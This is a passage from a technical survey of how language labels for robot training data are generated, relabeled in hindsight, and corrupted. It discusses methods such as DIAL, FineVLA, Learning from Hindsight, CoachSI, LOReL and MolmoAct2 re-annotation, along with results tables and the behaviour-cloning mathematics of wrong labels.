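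These labels are partly hindsight and partly prediction, because the model makes the plan from the instruction before it has seen what the robot did. An error in the original instruction can therefore carry over into every segment. LIBERO's instructions are accurate, so the experiments do not test this.

Kuramshin and colleagues report no measure of label accuracy and no human check. A worked example in their prompt shows how an error might arise. The task is to put the white mug on the left plate, but the steps move the mug to the right plate. The task and the steps might describe the scene from opposite viewpoints, but a policy trained on both receives no indication of that.

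The tests suit the question better than the labels do. In a counterfactual test, the researchers paired seven LIBERO scenes with instructions that the policy had learned in other scenes. In a separate test, they reworded the instructions for 14 familiar tasks without changing the scene or the goal. They used two policies, the VLA π0-FAST and the smaller Octo, which has no pretrained vision-language model. Kuramshin and colleagues give these success rates, with standard errors, for single-goal tasks.

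| Test | Policy | Original data | With segments | With reworded segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction in a familiar scene | Octo | 7 ± 4% | 27 ± 10% | 22 ± 15% |
| New instruction in a familiar scene | π0-FAST | 28 ± 18% | 31 ± 20% | 34 ± 16% |
| Familiar task in new words | Octo | 82 ± 2% | 76 ± 17% | 91 ± 6% |
| Familiar task in new words | π0-FAST | 47 ± 20% | 77 ± 7% | 67 ± 14% |

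Octo's improvement on new instructions is the most convincing result. Its success rate was between 17% and 27% at every mixing ratio the team tried, compared with 7% for the original data. The improvement came from the segments, since rewording their instructions added nothing on this test. For π0-FAST, the differences are far smaller than the standard errors.

Octo's gain on reworded tasks is weaker evidence because the team chose the mixing ratio and the stopping point for training based on their results. Two of the three ratios compared scored 69% and 73%, below the 82% that Octo reached on the original data.

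No policy trained on segments ever completed both goals of a two-goal instruction. In familiar scenes with new instructions, Octo trained on reworded segments completed one of the two goals 43% of the time, up from 13%. Such partial success is ambiguous, because a robot carrying out its usual task may achieve one of the new goals by accident. π0-FAST completed one goal in 73% of trials without training on any segments.

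Cutting up recordings gives the policy more sentences for each scene, but no movement that an operator did not make there. *CAST* (2025) goes beyond this limit by generating new actions along with the new instructions.

### Describing how a task is done

*FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels how a robot performs an action as well as the result. A typical dataset label, such as "pick up the cup", does not specify which arm the robot uses or which side it approaches from. FineVLA's labels cover ten aspects of a movement, including the arm, the point of contact, the direction of rotation and any failed attempts. The average label grew from 9 words to 97.

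*FineVLA* started with 972,247 recordings from ten public datasets and discarded those whose recorded actions did not match the robot's recorded positions. It grouped the remaining recordings of each task by similarity of movement and kept a few from each group, 47,159 in all. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, drafted a step-by-step description of each recording from video frames, and human annotators compared every draft with its video. According to the paper's appendix, they checked the order of events, the object, the arm, the point of contact, the direction of motion, the change in the object's state, and whether the draft described events that never happened.

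Hu and colleagues give no error rate for the finished labels, but they test the models that write such labels. On 1,030 questions about 500 videos outside the training data, Qwen3.5-Plus answered 52.6% correctly, so the human reviewers probably had many errors to fix. After fine-tuning on the corrected labels, the same model reached 71.0%, though only 57% on questions about path and rotation. The researchers offer the fine-tuned model as an annotator for future datasets, but they did not train any of their policies on its labels, so the experiments do not show how its errors affect a robot's behaviour. DIAL is the only one of these three projects to measure both the accuracy of its generated labels and the performance of policies trained on them.

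In their policy experiments, Hu and colleagues varied how often training used a detailed label instead of the original short one. In RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, their largest training mixture gave 71.8% success with short labels alone, 78.3% with detailed labels alone and 86.8% with equal shares of each. Two other combinations of data and policy design also did best with both label types.

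They attribute this to short labels conveying the goal and detailed ones conveying the method. Detailed descriptions also differ from the way people normally give commands, so a policy trained only on them gets no practice with short requests.

The benefit could also come partly from better recordings, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting accounts of the experiment is correct. In the main text, the detailed labels belong to 5,872 selected recordings and the short labels to more than 84,000. An equal mixture would then draw half its examples from a small set that the team chose for quality and variety. In the appendix, every recording has both kinds of label and only the language changes. The main text is also inconsistent about whether the mixing happens in pretraining or later fine-tuning. Until the researchers clear this up, the simulation results cannot isolate the effect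 of the words.

### Changing one detail of the command

In tests on a real two-armed robot, Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of the instruction's wording at evaluation time. They changed one detail of the instruction, such as "red pen" to "blue pen", and kept the objects and layout nearly the same. They ran ten trials of each variant and gave the robot partial credit for each step it completed in order. The scores are out of 100.

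| Detail under test | Short labels | Equal mixture | Detailed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the pen | 22 | 40 | 25 |
| Pen lying or standing | 24 | 47 | 41 |
| Grasp from above or from the side | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 | 80 |
| Left or right arm | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| None (clear the table) | 72 | 84 | 70 |
| None (stack two blocks) | 35 | 40 | 35 |

The equal mixture raised the scores in the last two rows by 12 and 5 points even though no detail of the instruction varied, so some of the improvement in the other rows probably reflects better movement. The gains for colour, pose and approach were larger, at 18 to 23 points, which suggests that the policy was also responding more to the words.

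Partial credit makes the size of that effect hard to judge. The colour task has five steps, from identifying the right pen to placing it in the cup. A score of 40 could mean that the robot always reached for the right pen but then failed to grasp it, or that it finished the task in 40% of trials and chose the wrong pen in the rest. Hu and colleagues also report that instruction violations fell from 34% to 12%, which is a more direct measure of instruction following, but they do not break this figure down by type of instruction.

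The labels that held the weaker policy back were true but lacked detail. According to the researchers, the short instructions gave no guidance on colour, pose or approach, so a policy trained only on them had little reason to connect words for these features with different movements. The better labels were more informative, as were those with spatial words in DIAL.

Another test combined familiar details in a new way. During training, the robot had used its left hand with the left bowl and its right hand with the right bowl. When it was told to use the left hand with the right bowl, the policy with short labels scored 0 and the equal mixture scored 10, equivalent to completing the first of five steps in half the trials. Hu and colleagues found that the policy could not connect the chosen arm with a bowl it had not been paired with in training. It had learned to respond to "left hand" only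 within commands it knew.

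## Turning failed attempts into examples of something else

Hindsight instructions can also describe a robot's own attempts, including those that failed at the assigned task. This practice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to increase a score called the reward. For robots the reward is often 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so a policy that never completes the task has nothing to learn from. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, stores each failed attempt a second time with the goal changed to something the robot did achieve.

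### Told green, reached blue

Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, give the example of a simulated arm that receives the instruction "reach the green cube" and touches the blue one. The training program stores each step of the attempt as an entry

$$(s_t,\; a_t,\; r_t,\; s_{t+1},\; \text{“reach the green cube”})$$

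which holds the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the instruction. Every reward in this copy marks a failure. The program then adds a copy in which the instruction is "reach the blue cube" and the moment of contact earns the reward for success.

Many of these methods learn a value $Q(s, a, g)$, which estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. If success earns 1 and touching either cube ends the attempt, the final movement has a value of 1 for "blue" and 0 for "green". An earlier movement gets its value from the best way to continue, so reaching forward may be useful for both goals. Because the value of the final movement depends on the instruction, the policy has to use the colour word to score well.

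A policy trained by behaviour cloning on only the relabelled copy learns that the movement suits the new instruction, "blue", but not that it fails for the original one, "green". *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that such training never uses the failure as evidence against those actions for the original goal.

### Where the new sentence comes from

When the goal is a position, the position the robot reached can serve as the new goal, but when the goal is a sentence, the new sentence has to come from a separate source. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) used the name "hindsight instruction relabeling" in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed access to a source of true descriptions, which could be a program, a captioning model or a person. A simulator makes this easy because a program can look up which object the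 arm touched and its colour.

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) replaced the program with a generator that learns from past successes. The agent moves around a simulated grid of ten objects and follows instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". When it succeeds, the instruction must be true of the final state, so the pair can be used to train the generator, a network that writes instructions. The generator started relabeling failures after 1,000 successes, when its accuracy was only about 20%. The agent improved anyway and supplied more successes to learn from, and the generator's accuracy eventually reached 78%. The agent performed almost as well as one given perfect labels by the simulator, while an agent without relabeling still succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps.

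This tolerance for errors depends on the kind of error. In a separate experiment, Cideron and colleagues swapped each of the four attributes in a label (shade, size, colour and type) with a probability of 50%. Only about one label in sixteen was entirely correct, but the agent still did 80% as well as with perfect labels. On average, two attributes per label were still right, and 1.7 were enough to pick out an object.

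*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino et al., 2023) reports a case in which labeling errors did more damage. The researchers used Flamingo, a vision-language model, to label about 10,000 episodes in which an agent in a simulated house lifted one of ten objects. With a plain question as the prompt, Flamingo named the object correctly 55% of the time, and an agent retrained on those labels lifted the requested object in 64% of trials. Adding 32 worked examples to the prompt raised label accuracy to 77% but lowered the agent's success rate to 53%.

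The plain question often led Flamingo to give wrong answers that named none of the ten objects, and these did little harm. With worked examples, its wrong answers almost always named another of the ten, so lifting a plane might be labelled "lift a car". Discarding the half of these labels in which Flamingo was least confident raised the agent's success rate from 53% to 79%. A labeller that can decline to answer may therefore be more useful than a more accurate one.

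### How Learning from Hindsight relabels a group of attempts

Xu and colleagues built that option into Learning from Hindsight, their method for relabeling a VLA's failures while it trains. The method extends GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at one instruction. In their simulation experiments, the policy made eight attempts at a time. Attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, receives the advantage

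$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes actions more likely if their attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

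Learning from Hindsight keeps the ordinary GRPO update and adds a second one for groups with a mean reward below 0.8. It picks one failed attempt at random and gives the video to a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, with a list of the objects in the scene. If the gripper didn't touch anything, the model should answer "Nothing", and the method discards the attempt. Otherwise the model writes one short command for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl".

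In a separate query, the model then watches each of the eight videos and judges whether the robot completed the new command. An attempt earns a reward of 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "no". All eight attempts share the new command because GRPO can only compare rewards for the same task. The relabelled group can therefore contain failures as well as successes, unlike a dataset of hindsight labels for cloning.

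In the team's experiments, removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option reduced the benefit. But the same model writes the command and judges whether the robot completed it, so a mistake about the scene could pass both stages. One published label describes the robot pouring a wine bottle's contents into a bowl, and Xu and colleagues warn that hallucinated labels remain possible.

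### Correcting for the changed instruction

The robot acted on the command $g$, "put the green container in the bowl", but the added update treats its actions as responses to $g'$, "put the tape in the bowl". *ARCHER* (2018) criticises hindsight experience replay for assuming that a policy would act the same way under either goal.

Röder and colleagues suggested this mismatch as one reason why accurate labels did surprisingly poorly in their hardest setting. Success was about 30% with accurate labels from the simulator, 40% without relabeling, and 65% with labels from an error-prone learned generator. They also suggested that the errors made the policy more robust, but each method had only five training runs, so the cause remains uncertain. In HIGhER's grid world, however, perfect labels did best.

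GRPO already weights each action by a ratio that compares its probability under the current policy with its probability when the robot took it. Xu and colleagues put the new instruction in the numerator:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)}$$

If an action is half as likely under the tape command as it was under the original one, it gets roughly half the weight. An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios from all earlier steps, because the instruction affects how the robot reached its current position. But over many steps, this product shrinks toward zero. The median ratio for a single step was 0.94, which over 100 steps multiplies out to about 0.002. In the team's data the median product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$, and both versions of the full correction they tried did worse than GRPO without relabeling. They therefore use only the current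 step's ratio and accept some bias. They also cap the relabeled part of the objective so that a few bad labels cannot dominate an update.

### Results in simulation and on a physical arm

Xu and colleagues tested Learning from Hindsight on LIBERO-PRO, using tasks that keep LIBERO's scenes but change the instructed goal. GRPO alone needed about 30 training steps to reach its best performance, while Learning from Hindsight matched it after 6, with a fifth as many robot attempts. Success on the Goal suite was still low, at 29% after 20 steps, compared with 23% for GRPO. A method that imitated the relabelled attempts reached only 1.5% there, although the team had to adapt it from work on language models.

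The clearest evidence that the instructions matter comes from a simulated task, "close the microwave", at which the policy initially never succeeded. The robot often handled a mug instead, and the hindsight instructions for its attempts included "Put the mug inside the microwave" and "Pull the microwave door open". After training that rewarded these attempts under their new instructions, success on the original command rose to 94%, and the robot stopped going for the mug when told to close the microwave. When the researchers shuffled the hindsight instructions among groups but left the movements and rewards unchanged, success fell to 0%, so the benefit depended on matching each instruction to the right behaviour.

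On a physical Franka arm, the policy started with 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks. The team then trained it to put the green container in the bowl, a new task at which it initially always failed, often because it grasped the tape whatever the command. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with Learning from Hindsight and 22% with GRPO alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different gap. The team also tested only this one command, so a policy that put the green container in the bowl regardless of the instruction would have scored just as well. Asking for the tape in the same scene would have detected such a policy.

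### Filing a coached success under the original request

In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabel in the opposite direction. They study long kitchen tasks in simulation, such as moving a croissant to a pan, then switching on the stove to heat it. Their policies can often do the separate steps but stall partway through the whole task. A vision-language model coaches the policy by choosing the next unfinished step from a prepared list and giving it as a new instruction, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." When a coached attempt succeeds, the researchers replace the step instructions with the original request and train the policy on the result.

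The effect of coaching depends on what the instruction asks for. In stalled attempts, naming the correct next step made the policy 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, though the absolute gain was only 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to 13%. Paraphrasing the whole request made no clear difference, and naming the wrong step lowered success on the task.

Tao and colleagues then tested the retrained policies without a coach on 18 tasks in unfamiliar kitchens. The policies differed only in the source and labels of a fifth of their training samples.

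| Additional training data | Success from the original request alone |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 47.4% |
| More human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The policy's own uncoached successes | 51.9% |
| Coached successes, step instructions kept | 51.7% |
| Coached successes, original request restored | 59.3% |

The last two rows contain the same kind of coached behaviour, so the gap of 7.6 points is good evidence that the label matters. The restored request also has an advantage, because the policy receives that wording at test time. The coach in the 59.3% result read a text description of the scene from the simulator. With a coach that saw only camera images, the result was 56.8%.

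The policy in these experiments has one network that predicts upcoming video frames and another that turns those predictions into movements. The researchers retrained only part of the video network. This supports their view that the policy could already perform the movements and needed to learn what should happen after a given request.

### When the success was an accident

A hindsight label can be true and still teach the wrong behaviour, because the result may have depended more on luck than on the actions. Suppose a dataset contains 90 throws of a ball towards a cup and 10 careful placements, and that throws succeed 20% of the time and placements 90%. A perfect annotator will label 18 throws and 9 placements "put the ball in the cup", and give the misses some other label. A policy cloned from these labels will respond to that instruction by throwing two times out of three. It will succeed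 43% of the time, compared with 90% if it always placed the ball.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that policies trained on target scores instead of sentences follow the same Bayes' rule that gave the odds between the mug and the cup. With hindsight labels, how strongly an instruction favours an action depends on how often that action led to the labelled result. Here, throwing is 9 times as common as placing in the recordings, but the instruction favours placing by only 4.5 to 1, so the policy is twice as likely to throw as to place. This calculation already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so more recordings of the same kind would not solve the problem.

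Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* when a policy trained on relabeled recordings can achieve its goal every time. The condition is that knowing a recording reached the goal must not improve predictions of how the world responded to the actions. The ball-throwing example fails this condition because the label "put the ball in the cup" reveals that the throw went in. Random starting positions don't violate it, since the policy can see where things are before it acts.

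Small amounts of chance can still matter if the outcome is rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the shortfall between the requested score and the average score obtained by

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest chance that a step has an unexpected result, $\alpha$ is the smallest share of recordings from any starting state that achieved the requested score, and $H$ is the number of steps. If only 1% of recordings achieve something and flukes account for half of those, then half of the examples teach a fluke. The damage also depends on what else is in the data. A lucky throw misleads the policy only if there was a better way to get the ball into the cup.

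How much this affects robots depends on the task. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that hindsight experience replay is unbiased when each action has a fixed result, and says this is true of many robotic environments. That is reasonable for a simulated arm reaching for a cube, but less so for real objects that slip or roll. *GCHR* (2025) reports that in a simulated pushing task with random noise added to the actions, methods that only imitate relabelled attempts were highly sensitive to the noise. The paper promotes a competing method, but its result is consistent with the theory.

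Paster and colleagues' remedy is to group recordings by what the agent did and label each group with its average result. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that information about luck can leak into such groups. A rough equivalent of these labels in language would be "throw the ball towards the cup", which fits the recording whether or not the ball goes in, although users usually care whether it does.

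The group comparison in Learning from Hindsight offers some protection against learning from lucky successes. Suppose eight relabelled attempts at "put the ball in the cup" include six throws, one of which goes in, and two successful placements. Cloning would copy the lucky throw along with the two placements. Under GRPO, the five misses count against throwing, and the advantages add up to about −2.6 for the throws and +2.6 for the placements. This calculation omits the correction for the changed instruction, and Xu and colleagues did not test the method on tasks where luck matters.

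### What each direction teaches about the words

Learning from Hindsight links a sentence to a visible result, which helps the policy distinguish objects such as the tape and the container. For this, it needs varied failures. If the Franka arm had grasped the tape in every attempt, every useful label in that scene would have mentioned the tape, and the policy could have predicted the arm's movements without using the instruction. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the method helped most when failures were diverse.

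CoachSI links a request to a series of steps, some of which the policy would not have taken on its own. People determined part of this link when they wrote the list of steps, and training passes it on to the policy. The same request now accompanies both picking up the croissant and turning on the burner, so the policy cannot choose its next movement from the words alone and has to look at the scene to see which step remains. A user who makes a long request wants this, but it makes it harder to tell how much the policy relies on the request. Tao and colleagues did not test whether the retrained policy would switch tasks if given a different request in the same kitchen.

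## How annotations come to disagree with the behaviour shown

Hindsight methods deliberately choose a sentence for a recording, but large robot datasets also contain many sentences that nobody checked against their recordings. Some of these are false, others are true but fit several behaviours equally well, and a few have nothing to do with the robot.

Vague and false labels have different effects on the pull of an instruction. For a desk with two drawers, the label "open the drawer" is vague. If annotators leave out the side equally often for both drawers, the ratio $P(l \mid o, a)/P(l \mid o, b)$ between opening the left one and opening the right one is 1, so the label gives a policy no reason to prefer either. Adding the side would fix it. The false label "open the right drawer" on a recording of the left drawer does more harm because it shifts the ratio towards the wrong drawer, and it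 needs to be replaced.

### False labels

A label can have the wrong verb, as in Holk and colleagues' example of an oven closing under the instruction "open the oven". It can have the wrong object, as when Flamingo labelled episodes in the simulated house with an object the agent had not lifted. It can also have the wrong direction, as with the left and right plates in the TREAD prompt, especially if the writer pictures the table from the opposite side.

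Some labels match the start of a behaviour but not its end. Holk and colleagues give the example of a recording labelled "Place bottle in box" that looks more like picking up a bottle. The robot has to pick up the bottle before placing it, so most of the video fits the label.

Failed attempts produce the same error if the annotator describes what the robot was trying to do. To prevent this in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) told the crowd workers labelling videos of a robot at a desk to write only instructions that the robot had completed. If it reached for a marker and missed, the label should be "Reach to the marker" or "Grasp next to the marker". The workers took this literally, and the resulting dataset contains "grasp next to the marker" 25 times and "grasp next to the stapler" 21 times.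 These labels are accurate, but few people would give a robot either instruction.

An instruction given before an episode becomes a false label when the operator does something else. The operators' prompts in *Interactive Language* would have helped to show how often this happens, but the team discarded them. In a dataset that keeps the original command, such an episode looks like the one where the robot was told to take the green container and took the tape.

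### True labels that leave out the difference

Nair and colleagues used a desk with two drawers, and their list of the 25 most common labels gives a rough measure of how vague the labels were. Labels for opening the left drawer appear 241 times, and labels for opening the right drawer appear 95 times. Another 86 are just "open the drawer" or "open drawer", so about a fifth of these drawer-opening labels don't specify which drawer the robot should open.

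Repeating a stock phrase over thousands of episodes is a separate issue. Fang and colleagues, who developed MolmoAct2, found 104 unique instructions across the 39,350 episodes of BC-Z, an older dataset from a Google robot, or an average of one for every 378 episodes. Their own two-armed dataset was more repetitive, with 34 original instructions for 34,500 demonstrations, or about one for every thousand.

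A label repeated across many recordings can still be true and specific, but it omits how those recordings differ. LIBERO-Goal has ten sentences for ten tasks, and each sentence fully identifies its task. But if a thousand recordings share the label "fold the clothes", the policy cannot learn from those labels which words go with folding the sleeves first, or with starting on the blue shirt.

### Labels that describe nothing

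Crowd-sourced collections also contain placeholder text. Fang and colleagues cite "lerobot_test" and "Test run" as task descriptions in data from LeRobot, Hugging Face's project for sharing robot recordings. In *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues found "Picture is not downloading, not able to view" among the instructions in BRIDGE, a collection of kitchen and tool-shop tasks. An annotator evidently reported a fault, and the complaint went into the dataset as a command. ALFRED, a simulated household dataset, contains the label "This step does not exist."

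"Do nothing" can be a correct description rather than a placeholder, because a robot that explores on its own often achieves nothing. The label becomes ambiguous when annotators also use it to mean that they couldn't tell what the robot did.

### Where the errors come from

The LeRobot placeholders probably spread because contributors type a description once and then record many episodes under it. Fang and colleagues selected 1,222 LeRobot datasets from 377 users, with 38,059 episodes (about 31 per dataset), and counted 1,322 tasks in their metadata. If that total counts each dataset's tasks separately, at most 100 datasets have more than one task, since every dataset has at least one, and the rest use a single description for all their episodes. A careless entry therefore affects a whole batch of episodes, as would a change of task that the contributor forgot to note.

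Other errors arise from limits on what the annotator can see. Holk and colleagues note that a head camera may miss the relevant object, something may block a wrist camera, and joint readings are of little help when tasks differ mainly in the state of an object. In one of their real-robot datasets, operators neglected the head camera in about 10% of recordings, which left part of the scene out of view. Holk and colleagues describe these problems as obstacles to automatic checking, but a person watching the same footage would face them too. The desk videos were only 64 by 64 pixels, so it must be hard to tell in them whether a gripper has touched a marker.

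Sampling frames sparsely loses information even when the view is good. The annotators for DIAL worked from two still images. The model that relabelled the MolmoAct2 data received 12 evenly spaced frames from each working camera. Community recordings last about 17 seconds on average, so the model received a frame about every second and a half. Demonstrations in the two-armed dataset average 75 seconds, which leaves more than six seconds between frames, long enough for the robot to pick something up and put it down unseen.

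### How LOReL uses noisy crowd labels

The desk recordings were difficult to label because they came from a robot that was still learning. Nair and colleagues took 3,000 episodes from a concurrent reinforcement-learning project and collected two crowd-written labels for each. The 6,000 labels included 1,699 distinct instructions. They then removed the episodes in which annotators reported that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing, which left 1,600 episodes.

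Many of the discarded labels were probably correct descriptions of a robot achieving nothing, and some of the remaining labels may have been wrong, so the 47% loss is not an error rate.

Their method, LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning), trains a classifier $R_\theta(s_0, s, l)$ to estimate whether the change from an initial image $s_0$ to a later image $s$ fulfils the instruction $l$, instead of copying the recorded actions. To act, the robot generates candidate sequences of movements, uses a separate video-prediction model to forecast the result of each, and carries out the sequence whose forecast the classifier scores highest. The labels are therefore needed only for training the classifier to recognise results, and the video model learns from the recordings without any language.

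Nair and colleagues deliberately accept some wrong training examples for the classifier. For positive examples on the real robot, they pair any image from the first quarter of an episode with any image from the last quarter. This yields far more examples than using only the first and last images, but a few will show a drawer that is not open yet. For negative examples, they pair the instruction with images from an episode that has a different label. Some of these are also wrong, because "open left drawer" and "open the left drawer" count as different labels. If the 1,600 episodes keep both their labels and sampling is uniform, this one pair of phrases makes about 4.5% of the negatives for "open left drawer" false.

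The classifier can tolerate such errors because the planner only needs its scores to be in the right order. Suppose that a share $p$ of the positive examples for "open left drawer" really show that drawer opening, and that a share $q$ of the negatives do too. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best-fitting classifier gives these scores:

$$R(\text{drawer opens}) = \frac{p}{p+q}, \qquad R(\text{anything else}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p)+(1-q)}$$

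With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.05$, the scores are 0.95 and 0.10. Opening the drawer keeps the higher score as long as $p$ is greater than $q$, so even many errors need not reverse the robot's choice. This simplified calculation assumes plenty of data and treats everything other than opening the drawer as one outcome.

Another kind of negative example swaps the first and last images, so that the drawer closes under the instruction to open it. This trains the classifier to detect the direction of change, which helps prevent the error in the oven example. Swapping the images doesn't help with a label such as "open and close the drawer", which the crowd workers used 28 times, because if the drawer starts and ends closed, the two images look the same in either order.

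### What LOReL's results say about noise

On the real robot, LOReL completed 66% of 50 trials across five tasks. Nair and colleagues also tested versions with one part of the method removed.

| Version | Success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 66% |
| Without the swapped images | 36% |
| Positives from first and last images only | 32% |
| Without removing "do nothing" and unclear episodes | 26% |

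The last row shows that the tolerance for noise has a limit. With nearly half the episodes labelled as doing nothing, success at "reach the marker" fell from 70% to zero. The researchers suggest that these episodes displaced others among the negative examples. A classifier can reject a motionless scene without learning to distinguish a marker from a stapler. The filter removed both accurate and mistaken "do nothing" labels, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from the mistaken ones.

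The comparison with imitation took place in simulation, on 50,000 episodes generated by a random policy. LOReL averaged 56% on six tasks, and Nair and colleagues report that it beat language-conditioned behaviour cloning by more than 25%. The cloned policy had learned only a rough direction of movement for each task. But a program wrote these labels from the true positions of the objects, so they contained no human error. The result shows that LOReL copes better with poor behaviour, but the team would have had to clone a policy from the crowd-labelled recordings too to show the same for poor labels.

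### Re-annotating the MolmoAct2 data

For MolmoAct2, Fang and colleagues tried to correct the instructions instead of filtering them. They gave a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, the sampled frames and the original instruction, and asked it for a command covering everything the arm did. In the prompt, they warned that the arm might be pushing an object instead of grasping it, and told the model to check the wrist camera before describing a grasp. They also set a random target length between 5 and 25 words to vary the wording.

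The number of distinct instructions across the whole training mixture doubled, from 71,121 to 146,485. The table gives the figures for six of the seven datasets, with distinct instructions as a share of episodes in brackets.

| Dataset | Original | Re-annotated |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 two-armed data | 34 (0.1%) | 11,448 (35%) |
| BC-Z | 104 (0.3%) | 9,981 (25%) |
| RT-1 (Google kitchen robot) | 598 (0.7%) | 16,729 (19%) |
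| Community LeRobot data | 707 (1.5%) | 16,205 (34%) |
| BridgeData V2 | 19,973 (37%) | 35,096 (66%) |
| DROID (Franka arms in many locations) | 49,623 (67%) | 55,905 (75%) |

Asking for an 8-word description of one recording and a 15-word description of another will produce different sentences even if the robot did the same thing in both, so more distinct sentences do not necessarily carry more information. Word-count targets can also conflict with the request to leave nothing out, since nobody can list every action of a 75-second demonstration in 5 words.

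Fang and colleagues do not report a human check of the new labels' accuracy. The prompt presents the original instruction as the task, so a plausible but false instruction could bias the model's interpretation of the video, as it could in TREAD. A placeholder like "Test run" is less likely to mislead the model because it suggests no particular behaviour. The method therefore seems better suited to replacing placeholders than to correcting a false instruction like "open the oven".

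The MolmoAct2 experiments do not isolate the effect of re-annotation on the policy, because none of them compared old labels with new ones. The researchers tested the contributions of the pretrained model, its connection to the action expert and several training choices, all on LIBERO with its original instructions. They also left the additional annotations out of the final training on DROID to keep the comparison with other policies fair. MolmoAct2's success rate of 87% on a real DROID-style robot, against 45% for the VLA π0.5, is therefore not evidence that the new labels helped.

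### What the language audit counted

Wanna and colleagues examined the wording of seven datasets, covering robot manipulation, household simulation and spoken navigation. They found 577 distinct commands in RT-1. Negations and conditions such as "if" or "unless" occurred in fewer than 2% of instructions. They also used a language model to convert the sentences into vectors and counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation. RT-1 needed 27, BRIDGE 115 and ALFRED 165, compared with 393 for GLUE, a standard collection of English test sentences.

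Most objects in the manipulation datasets appear with fewer than ten verbs, and in RT-1 and LIBERO-10 with fewer than five. If robots in a dataset only ever open a particular drawer, the verb "open" adds no information beyond the noun, so the policy has no reason to learn what the verb means. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same team, also reports highly repetitive, template-like commands in many datasets.

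The audit's percentages are not comparable with those for MolmoAct2, probably because the audit counted each instruction again at every time step. Wanna and colleagues report that 0.02% of RT-1's 3.7 million commands are distinct, while the 0.7% in the table implies a total of about 85,000 episodes.

Wanna and colleagues note that typing mistakes and other noise inflate the diversity scores of BRIDGE and ALFRED. One BRIDGE instruction counts as a conditional only because the annotator typed "if" instead of "of" in "the middle if the table". A complaint about a picture that won't download also adds unusual vocabulary.

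None of these figures is therefore a rate of false labels. The MolmoAct2 paper and the language audits give examples of bad labels or counts of distinct labels for BridgeData V2, DROID, the wider Open X-Embodiment collection and the community LeRobot data, but no audited share of labels that contradict the behaviour. Holk and colleagues injected the 30% mismatch rate in their experiments themselves. An audited rate would require people to watch a random sample of recordings and judge each label, as Xiao and colleagues did for DIAL's generated sentences.

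Wanna and colleagues also tested the OpenVLA policy on reworded instructions for the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. GPT-4o replaced verbs and nouns or rearranged the grammar, while the scenes and goals stayed the same. For example, "Put both the cream cheese box and the butter in the basket" became "In the basket, place both the cream cheese and the butter." Average success fell from 66% to 32%, and the drop was too consistent across the ten tasks to attribute to chance.

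The drop is striking because another VLA did well on LIBERO-10 without any instructions. Unfamiliar wording can evidently disrupt a policy even when it hardly needs the instruction to identify the task. Rewording hurt LOReL less. Its success in simulation fell from 56% to 46% when volunteers rephrased the commands creatively, and from 40% to 21% without its pretrained language encoder. The tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison with OpenVLA. The audit also did not include a policy trained on more varied language, so it cannot show that repetitive labels caused OpenVLA's failures.

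## What imitation learning does with a wrong label

We can calculate how a given share of wrong labels would affect a policy that fits its data perfectly, even without an audited error rate for the large robot datasets. The effect depends on both the error rate and how common each task is in the scene. If a task is rare, a modest error rate is enough to make the policy perform the common task when given the rare task's instruction.

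### A mixture of tasks

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that, with unlimited data, maximising the behaviour-cloning score is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the recorded distribution of actions and the policy's. This divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero only when they match. If the instruction is part of the input, the ideal policy therefore responds to a scene $o$ and an instruction $l$ with the same distribution of actions as the recordings with that scene and label.

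Let $z$ be the task that the demonstrator was really doing. Assume that once we know the scene and the task, the label tells us nothing more about the movement. Then the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid o, l) = \sum_z P(z \mid o, l)\, P(a \mid o, z), \qquad P(z \mid o, l) \propto P(z \mid o)\, P(l \mid o, z)$$

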